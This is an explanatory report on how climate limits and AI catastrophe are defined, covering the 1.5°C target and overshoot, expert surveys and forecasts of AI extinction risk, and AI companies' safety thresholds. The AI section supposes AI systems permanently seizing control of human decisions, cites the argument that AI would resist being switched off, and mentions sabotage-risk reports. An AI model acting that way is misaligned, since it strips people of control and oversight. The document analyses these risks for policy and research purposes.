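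The history of the carbon budget supports their doubts about a fixed date. In 2021 the IPCC reported that its budget for 1.5°C was 300–350 billion tonnes larger than in its assessment seven or eight years earlier, after allowing for emissions in between. Better methods had added at least seven years of emissions to the budget. More recently, the estimate for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C remained at 130 billion tonnes from one annual update to the next, although the world had emitted another 42 billion. A countdown clock based on these estimates would have shown the same time remaining in both years. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* attributes the unchanged budget to a smaller-than-expected rise in estimated human-caused warming.

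There is also a good case for deadlines. A politician can promise to limit the temperature in 2100 and do nothing before leaving office, but a date 12 years away makes it easier to ask what the current government will do. A week after the 2018 report, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the country's targets. In June 2019 Parliament replaced its 2050 goal of an 80% cut in emissions with net zero, and New Zealand's parliament wrote 1.5°C into law that November.

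These laws took the 2050 date from the IPCC's pathways and each made a particular government responsible for meeting it. Setting a legal deadline is safer than predicting a catastrophe, because the date still matters if nothing dramatic happens on it. But Britain had binding climate targets long before the headline, so the headline may have contributed little. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions were 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, with no sign of a 45% cut. It is still unknown whether people will feel deceived when 2030 arrives.

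### One year above the limit

In January 2025 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, announced that 2024 had been about 1.55°C warmer than 1850–1900. It was the first calendar year above 1.5°C, and some people took this to mean that the world had broken the Paris limit.

Human-caused warming in 2024 was only 1.36°C, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*. The rest of that year's observed warming came from unusually warm North Atlantic waters and from El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. In 2025 observed warming fell to 1.39°C. If a single year decided whether the limit was broken, the world would have broken it in 2024 and been back within it in 2025, although human-caused warming had not fallen.

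Scientists who pointed out that the limit refers to a long-term average were right, but the treaty does not say so explicitly. Their correction may also have sounded too reassuring. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025 that a first year above 1.5°C most probably falls within the 20-year period whose average will reach the limit. In May 2026 the WMO estimated a 75% chance that the average for 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5°C, according to the Red Cross and Red Crescent's Climate Centre.

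### What the International Court of Justice made of it

The small island states then brought the 1.5°C limit before the International Court of Justice. Law students in the Pacific had started a campaign, which Vanuatu's government took up, and it led the UN General Assembly to ask the court what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

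The International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal", although the Paris Agreement uses a stronger verb for 2°C. The court relied on governments' later decisions, such as their 2021 resolution in Glasgow to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. The ambiguity that had helped everyone agree in 2015 lasted about six years before these decisions largely removed it.

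The judges also narrowed the freedom that governments thought they had over their pledges. Each pledge must reflect a country's highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. A government must show "due diligence", which means doing what a responsible government with its resources could reasonably do. It does not break the law just because the world gets too warm. The court applied a similar duty under customary law, which binds all states, including any that leave the Paris Agreement. A state may break the law by failing to act, for instance if it licenses or subsidises fossil fuels without regard to the harm.

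A state that breaks these duties may owe compensation, but the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The judges did not calculate any country's share of the carbon budget or choose a probability of staying below 1.5°C. They combined an exact number for the shared aim with a vague standard for each state's conduct, which courts will have to interpret case by case. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against Switzerland in April 2024, partly because the government had not quantified its national emissions limit, through a carbon budget or otherwise.

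The advisory opinion gives claimants and national courts an argument against weak pledges that the Paris text alone had not clearly given them. But it is not binding, so it is not a trigger like the fine that would have prevented failure in the chip game.

### When the limit fails

In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Limiting Overshoot*. Overshoot means passing 1.5°C for a time and then coming back below it. UNEP had previously called staying below the limit unlikely, but in this report it called that impossible for the first time, according to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*. In its annual report on the gap between pledges and goals, published in October, UNEP estimated that warming would peak at around 1.7–1.8°C mid-century even in the best case, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

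Some people took this to mean the limit was finished. The Irish Times ran the headline *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026). The UN's information office for Western Europe, UNRIC, announced the October report in *Climate* (2026) under the title "The 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement is no longer viable". But UNEP itself wrote that countries could still "keep the goals of the Paris Agreement within reach". The research institute Climate Analytics feared the September report could discourage people because it barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels, and titled its response *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026).

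UNEP redefined what meeting the 1.5°C limit involves. Its earlier 1.5°C scenario assumed that deep emissions cuts had begun in 2020. The new one assumes that they start from 2025, and gives a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the UNEP text containing these figures. The Paris negotiators had left out the odds and the date, but UNEP had to state them because nobody can otherwise distinguish an overshoot from a failure. The phrase "well below" 2°C is loose enough that UNEP still counts a peak of 1.7–1.8°C as meeting it.

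The new definition also makes governments look closer to success. Countries' pledges for 2035, including those that depend on outside help, would leave annual emissions 25 billion tonnes above the old scenario but only 16 billion above the new one. The change of scenario reduces the gap by more than a third without any government promising further cuts. UNEP published both figures, but most people will probably hear only the smaller one.

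Others want to keep 1.5°C as a benchmark. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that it remained the goal but "must now be approached from above", as Argus Media reported. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) proposed a stricter aim, to get back below 1.5°C by 2100, ideally to 1.2–1.3°C. It projects 2.7°C of warming in 2100 under current policies, and 1.9°C if governments keep every promise. A benchmark can still show how far off course governments are, and their duty of due diligence doesn't end when warming passes 1.5°C. But a government can use a promised return late in the century to excuse higher emissions now.

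Returning to 1.5°C would require removing far more carbon dioxide than people remove now. If a trillion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C, cooling it by 0.2–0.3°C means removing roughly 450–650 billion tonnes more than people emit, or 9–13 billion tonnes a year for fifty years. Cutting methane emissions could provide some of the cooling. But planting and regrowing forests currently offsets only about half of the 3.8 billion tonnes a year from permanent deforestation, and the Global Carbon Project calculates that newer removal methods remove less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

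Temperature is also a poorer indicator when it is falling than when it is rising. The IPCC expects surface temperatures to fall gradually if people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, but sea level would take centuries to millennia to start falling. Governments could bring warming back to 1.5°C in 2100 and declare the goal met while the sea was still rising around the island states that had asked for the limit.

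## Definitions of AI catastrophe in research and expert surveys, 2002 to 2026

Researchers who study AI catastrophes have not agreed on what to measure. Some count deaths, others ask whether humanity could recover, and a few definitions include disasters in which nobody dies. Climate negotiators, by contrast, agreed on temperature as the thing to limit, though they argued for years about how much warming was too much.

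### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A danger may be personal, local or global. It is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or ruins their prospects for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". By this definition a conventional world war, however horrible, is not an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover.

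Besides extinction, Bostrom included futures in which people survive but can never develop much further, and futures in which an advanced civilization achieves only a tiny part of what it could have. Deciding whether such a future counts requires a view about what makes a future good. The philosopher Toby Ord used a similarly broad definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, describing existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

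Many people use "existential risk" more narrowly. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by the think tank IEET, observed that the term more often refers to extinction alone. A reader told that a researcher puts existential risk at 10% may therefore be thinking of a different event than the researcher was.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term that includes disasters from which people recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They wrote that an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify, while a pandemic that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would. They did not set a precise cut-off within this thousandfold range because they saw no need for one yet.

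Other writers turned the top of this range into a threshold. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gave its definition as at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. A paper submitted to the UN's disaster-reduction office later used the same figures. The threshold became firmer through repetition, as the two-degree limit did, without any new argument for it.

The threshold also covers some familiar causes of death. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) notes that heart disease and strokes kill more than 20 million people a year, yet nobody calls them a global catastrophe. The definition seems to assume a new and sudden event, which would exclude slow disasters as well as familiar ones.

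### Shares of the population and an act of Congress

"Climate Endgame", a 2022 article by Luke Kemp and others about the worst outcomes of climate change, reserves "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. It calls a loss of 10% "global decimation". In a population of about 8.3 billion, these losses would be roughly 2.1 billion and 830 million deaths. The first figure is about 200 times the 10 million deaths that other writers use to define "global catastrophic risk".

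Even Kemp has not kept to one figure. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, which he co-wrote, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) used 10% for a global catastrophe and called it a "non-prescriptive anchoring point". They avoided the term "existential risk", noting that even defining it requires judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction.

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. The definition includes no numbers. The act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition.

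Willis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote the assessment the act required. They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and reduced human capability, which includes people's control over their own environment. They argued that counting deaths alone was not enough because a disaster could kill few people and still bring civil society to a halt. They left "reduced human capability" loosely defined so that people with different ideas of a good life could use it.

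They also chose not to rank the dangers by probability. There was too little evidence for reliable estimates of some dangers, including AI. They also worried that a single figure would be more misleading than informative when comparing dangers as different as an asteroid and a new technology.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguished "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. In the decisive type, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the accumulative type, smaller harms from AI, such as misinformation and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh argued that Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event overlooks this second route to the same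 outcome.

The distinction between sudden and gradual catastrophe matters most when choosing indicators. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon might warn of a sudden catastrophe, but it would probably miss a gradual one, in which no single model or incident looks catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Its definition of a catastrophe covers both "several million fatalities" and severe disruption of the global social and political order.

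### Two test cases

The definitions classify two hypothetical cases very differently. In the first, terrorists use AI to start a pandemic that kills 50 million people, after which the world recovers fully. In the second, AI systems permanently take control of every important decision, but nobody dies.

| Definition | 50 million deaths, full recovery | Permanent loss of control, no deaths |
|---|---|---|
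| Existential risk (Bostrom, Ord) | No | Yes, if it ruins the long-term future |
| Decisive or accumulative existential risk (Kasirzadeh) | No | Depends on how people lost control |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | Yes | Yes, if it seriously damages well-being |
| Loss of 10% or 25% of the population (Kemp and co-authors) | No | No |
| Global catastrophic risk (US act) | Probably | Probably |
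| Existential risk (US act) | No | No |
| Four kinds of consequence (Willis and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, as reduced human capability |
| Catastrophic risk (Chin) | Yes | Yes, if it severely disrupts the global order |

The pandemic would kill about 50 million people, five times the 10 million threshold. That is about 0.6% of humanity, far below any of the percentage thresholds. Definitions that require permanent damage also exclude it, because the world would recover.

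The takeover is harder to classify. AI systems originate on Earth, so if they built a flourishing civilization, they would arguably fulfill the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". That argument is harder to make under Ord's and Kasirzadeh's definitions, which refer to humanity. People could still disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI control wastes humanity's potential. A sudden takeover could fit Kasirzadeh's decisive type, but a slow and peaceful handover fits neither of her types exactly, because the accumulative type ends in a collapse.

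None of the purely numerical cut-offs covers both cases, but the vague wording of the 2008 book and the US act can. A law that defines catastrophe only by deaths and dollar losses, as some American AI laws do, could also miss a takeover. Drafters who want a precise definition that includes takeovers would have to describe loss of control separately.

### How wording changes survey answers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues expected the wording to affect the answers, so they gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

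| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Any disaster caused by people's failure to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the question about control describes a narrower event, which cannot be more probable. Yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, perhaps because a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The effect may be smaller than it looks, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Adding a time limit should also have lowered the estimates, but it left the median unchanged and reduced the mean by less than two percentage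 points.

A journalist could accurately report from the first row either that the typical researcher sees a 1 in 20 chance of disaster or that the average estimate is about 1 in 6. Grace and colleagues reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) summarised the survey as showing that roughly 40% saw a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes", a term that by most of the definitions above includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

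Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Respondents also expected the first milestone in 17 years when asked to name a year for a given probability, but in 34 years when asked to give a probability for certain years. Any estimate of the risk "after human-level AI" depends on which milestone the person making it has in mind.

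Better wording would not remove all the disagreement, because experts who define extinction in the same way can still disagree if some have never heard the arguments that others accept. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts, many of whom knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to resist being switched off.

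### What remained when the definitions were exact

The Forecasting Research Institute used much stricter definitions in a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts, some of them in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period had died by its end. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

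| Median probability by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts rated catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters rated it almost six times as likely. Both groups used the same definitions and spent months exchanging arguments, but the experts' estimates were still six to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The groups therefore disagreed about what would happen, not merely about what the words meant.

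These definitions exclude a takeover without deaths and can exclude slow disasters. If a series of crises killed 1.5% of the population every year for 20 years, about a quarter of the people alive at the start would die. But only about 7% would die in any five-year period, so the tournament's rules would not count the crises as a catastrophe.

Nobody knows yet which group was right about extinction, but both underestimated the pace of AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. This is some evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of risk, though the institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

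The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of several hundred experts who forecast such things as how much of America's electricity AI will use in 2030. Researchers can score those forecasts within a few years, which they cannot do for forecasts of extinction.

### Why a bare "p(doom)" cannot be compared

AI researchers use "p(doom)" as slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to disaster. People often give a single number without stating the outcome, date or conditions they are assuming.

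In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. This is much more informative than a bare p(doom) because it specifies an outcome and a date. Ord's 2020 book gave a similar figure for the risk from AI, 1 in 10, but over a century, and he included permanent losses of potential that fall short of extinction. Hubinger's estimate therefore describes a much more urgent danger.

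It is hard to convert an estimate of the risk over one decade into an estimate of the risk by 2100. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance per decade would grow to about 54% by 2100. But if most of the danger comes in the few years when AI first surpasses people, someone who expects those years soon might put the risk by 2100 only slightly above 10%.

The conditions attached to a question can matter just as much. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reused the first AI Impacts question at a talk at Harvard in March 2026, but told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The AI researchers' median in 2023, without that assumption, was 5%.

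The tenfold gap between the audience's answers and the researchers' is not a reliable measure of how much more worried the audience was. Kestin and Soares pointed out that people had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The audience also picked from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. The added assumption may also have raised their answers. Ord's estimate, by contrast, already allowed for people taking the danger more seriously in future.

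One person could give both Hubinger's figure and the Harvard audience's later one without contradiction. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 70% if nobody restrains the companies and 10% if somebody does, and thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody will. Her overall estimate is then 34%. If she also thinks that a third of this risk is extinction within a decade, she puts the chance of that outcome at about 11%. Comparing Hubinger's estimate with hers would require knowing what he assumed about governments and companies and what he meant by "more than".

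### The case for loose terms

Vague terms have helped researchers work together on problems. Bostrom and Cirkovic argued that large asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war belong in the same field because each would fill the atmosphere with soot and dust. A strict cut-off might have excluded some of these events before anyone had studied them. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) reported that researchers still debated the definition and its thresholds, so the field has long managed without settling them.

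Leaving out the probability can also make agreement easier. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of researchers, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement specified an exact outcome but gave no probability, and far fewer people would probably have signed it if it had. Sunstein described this kind of agreement, in which people accept a conclusion without settling the reasons for it.

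A 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that even very large gaps between p(doom) estimates can depend on the question asked. This weakens the defence that rough numbers are good enough to reveal large disagreements. The study included 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was about how soon disaster might come and how complete it would be.

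In the same study, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The million-year threshold gives "permanent" a precise meaning, but nobody could check whether a collapse had met it.

A more practical approach is to ask about a smaller disaster and state all the conditions. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's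 o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done so. Because the experts had stated the condition, readers could tell which estimate now applied.

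## The promise to define intolerable AI risk and the thresholds companies set, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. In the Bletchley Declaration, they agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not define the phrase, and the American and Chinese governments both accepted it. The phrase, like "dangerous" in the climate treaty, described something to avoid but did not commit anyone to a limit.

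Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies made a more specific commitment. They promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks from their models, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they had chosen the thresholds, and check whether their models had breached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

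The phrase "would be deemed" does not specify who decides, but in practice the companies did. They were to choose the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and then assess their own models. They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes one further condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

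At Seoul, 27 governments and the EU also said they would identify thresholds themselves before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed on none there, so the companies' thresholds became the main result of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety frameworks, the documents that contain these thresholds. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

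### The harm each company wants to prevent

Five leading developers describe the harm very differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm" and gives both a number of casualties and a sum of money for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) uses "catastrophic risk" in "its plain meaning". The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

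| Company | Harm | Deaths | Money | Limit on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "High" and "Critical" capability levels |
| Anthropic | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No general figure | No figure | Capability or usage thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | No figure | No figure | "Critical Capability Levels" |
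| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | No general figure | No general figure | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario |
| xAI | Attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | No capability thresholds, though an earlier draft had them |

Suppose terrorists use AI to shut down a power grid, killing 500 people and causing $5 billion in damage. This is well above xAI's figures but below both of OpenAI's, and it almost certainly falls outside Anthropic's description. Meta would count the attack only if it matched an outcome on its list. Readers can't tell from Google DeepMind's wording whether it would count.

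Anthropic explains in a footnote that it avoids statutory definitions of "catastrophic" and uses the word's plain meaning. It addresses laws such as California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk by casualties and dollar damage, in separate compliance documents. The company therefore works with two meanings of the word. The plain meaning can cover a takeover in which nobody dies, which a death count would miss, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that Anthropic has misjudged a risk. The policy is more specific about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for which "catastrophic" means events at least as bad as COVID-19.

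Loss of control over AI systems is the least defined harm. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had set no tolerance for it and Google DeepMind called its levels for misaligned models "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The five companies had severity thresholds, or at least descriptions of severity, but no risk thresholds, because none stated how probable a catastrophe could be before they would consider the risk intolerable.

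### Why the limits are on capabilities

Capability thresholds appeal to companies because testing for a capability is much easier than estimating a risk. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about who might attack and how vulnerable a society is, and a risk estimate needs both. A risk threshold would also force a company to decide openly how to weigh deaths against benefits, which it otherwise does implicitly whenever it releases a model.

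A company may set one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology without noticing that the first allows far more risk than the second. If it expressed both in expected deaths, it could compare them and spend its safety budget where it would save the most lives. Koessler and colleagues also observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict if, for example, attackers can't get access to the model or society has strengthened its defences.

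A limit on risk also lets companies look for cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may keep poor ones in use. But the regulator then has to check each company's risk estimates, and possibly make its own.

Anyone who sets a risk threshold must also choose a baseline. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually preferred to limit the risk a model adds. It is unclear whether the baseline should include the risk from competitors' models. If it does, each company can point to the others' recklessness to show that its own model adds little risk.

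Raman and colleagues were more doubtful that estimates could produce a clear threshold. For rare or unprecedented disasters, they wrote, an estimate may give only a very broad range. They recommended that companies, governments and others work together to set "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. In practice, this is close to what Koessler and colleagues proposed, since both groups wanted estimates to inform the thresholds without determining them.

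They disagreed more about scope. Koessler and colleagues concentrated on public safety and security. Raman and colleagues objected that the companies' focus on misuse of advanced capabilities neglects misinformation, large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. Their own definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm from "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". This definition covers slow catastrophes that a test for weapons capabilities would miss, but it is hard to imagine how to test for such harm. A threshold based on it would therefore be difficult to design so that people could assess a breach, as the Seoul condition requires.

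### From 1,000 deaths to a laboratory test

Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. To do this, a company has to describe the steps that lead from an AI capability to the harm and find the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. A worked example shows how much each step depends on judgement. The tolerated probability in the example comes from real regulation, but the other numbers are invented.

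According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, regulators accept a yearly probability of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in a million as acceptable and 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. If a company adopted the looser British figure, its model could raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people by no more than 1 in 10,000.

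Suppose that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, and that safeguards stop 90% of them, which leaves two. A group that succeeds in making a weapon still has to avoid the police and use the weapon effectively, and the company puts its chance of doing so at 1 in 500. If the model raises each group's chance of making the weapon by *d*, the yearly probability of disaster rises by about

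20 × 0.1 × 0.002 × *d* = 0.004 × *d*.

To keep this below 0.0001, *d* can be no more than 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

In principle, the company can test for this by giving volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, letting half of them use the model, and comparing how many succeed in each group. But if 5% succeed without the model, reliably detecting a rise to 7.5% takes about 1,500 people in each group. A company that needs an answer for every new model will probably use something cheaper, such as a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Someone then has to judge which test score corresponds to a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

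The result is also very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Largest tolerable rise in the chance of making the weapon |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 percentage points |
| Safeguards stop 50% of groups instead of 90% | 0.5 points |
| 200 groups try instead of 20 | 0.25 points |
| The company tolerates 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 | 0.025 points |

The company controls only its safeguards and how much risk it tolerates, and it probably knows little about how many groups would attempt an attack. It also has to decide what its limit covers. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 for all disasters combined, biological attacks can account for only part of that risk. American rocket launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, then replaced this with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. A limit on deaths within one year would also miss weapons that take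 several years to develop.

Multiplying the numbers assumes they are independent, but a group clever enough to get around the safeguards is probably also better at avoiding the police. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that most current models of AI risk make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Without it, modelers have to estimate how every pair of factors is related, which means ten pairs for a model with five factors and 45 for a model with ten.

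The calculation is still useful because critics can change a number they dispute and see how the result changes, as they can with the weights Schneider and Mastrandrea gave to different climate impacts. They can't do that with a phrase like "meaningful uplift", which may rest on the same guesses without showing them.

### How precise the published frameworks are

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The median framework scored 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting what others had already written down.

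The frameworks scored especially badly on risk tolerance, which means stating the most risk a company will accept.

| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |

Several companies did much better at describing the harm in words. Meta scored 75% for its list of outcomes, and xAI 50% for its figures. But no company scored above 10% for combining severity with probability, and none documented how it set its risk tolerance. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for giving their capability thresholds in numbers. OpenAI was an exception. One of its thresholds for self-improving AI is progress equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

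The scores measure what companies put in writing, which is a limited guide to how safe they are. A company could score well for defining a threshold that is much too high, or score badly while taking careful precautions that it doesn't publish. The criteria come from an earlier framework by some of the same researchers, who describe the standard as aspirational. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Another rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it considered more than the frameworks. The finding on probability depends less on these choices, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a tolerated probability.

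The thresholds had changed little by September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts. They described the thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based" and wrote that "meaningful uplift" was too vague to enforce consistently. Their assessment is not fully independent of the 2025 rating, because two people worked on both. The workshop participants did not agree on the best way to model the risks. They warned that it will get harder to estimate how much AI helps attackers, because attacks carried out without AI will soon be difficult to find.

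### Thresholds that companies reworded

A threshold's vagueness matters most when a model comes close to it. By 2025, some models were close enough that companies could no longer dismiss the question of whether the models had crossed a threshold, while several companies were still revising their frameworks.

xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. A month earlier xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, according to Stelling and colleagues. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't establish why xAI removed them.

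In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons. Anthropic had narrowed those protections eight days earlier, in what it called a minor revision. Its revision log shows that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model (Anthropic, 2026).

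The next difficult threshold concerned AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for more capable models.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The old one had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally commit Anthropic to the industry-wide measures. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This reasoning is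 similar to that of a player in the chip game who expects nobody else to contribute.

Anthropic retained a conditional promise to delay development. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead and whether the argument is strong enough.

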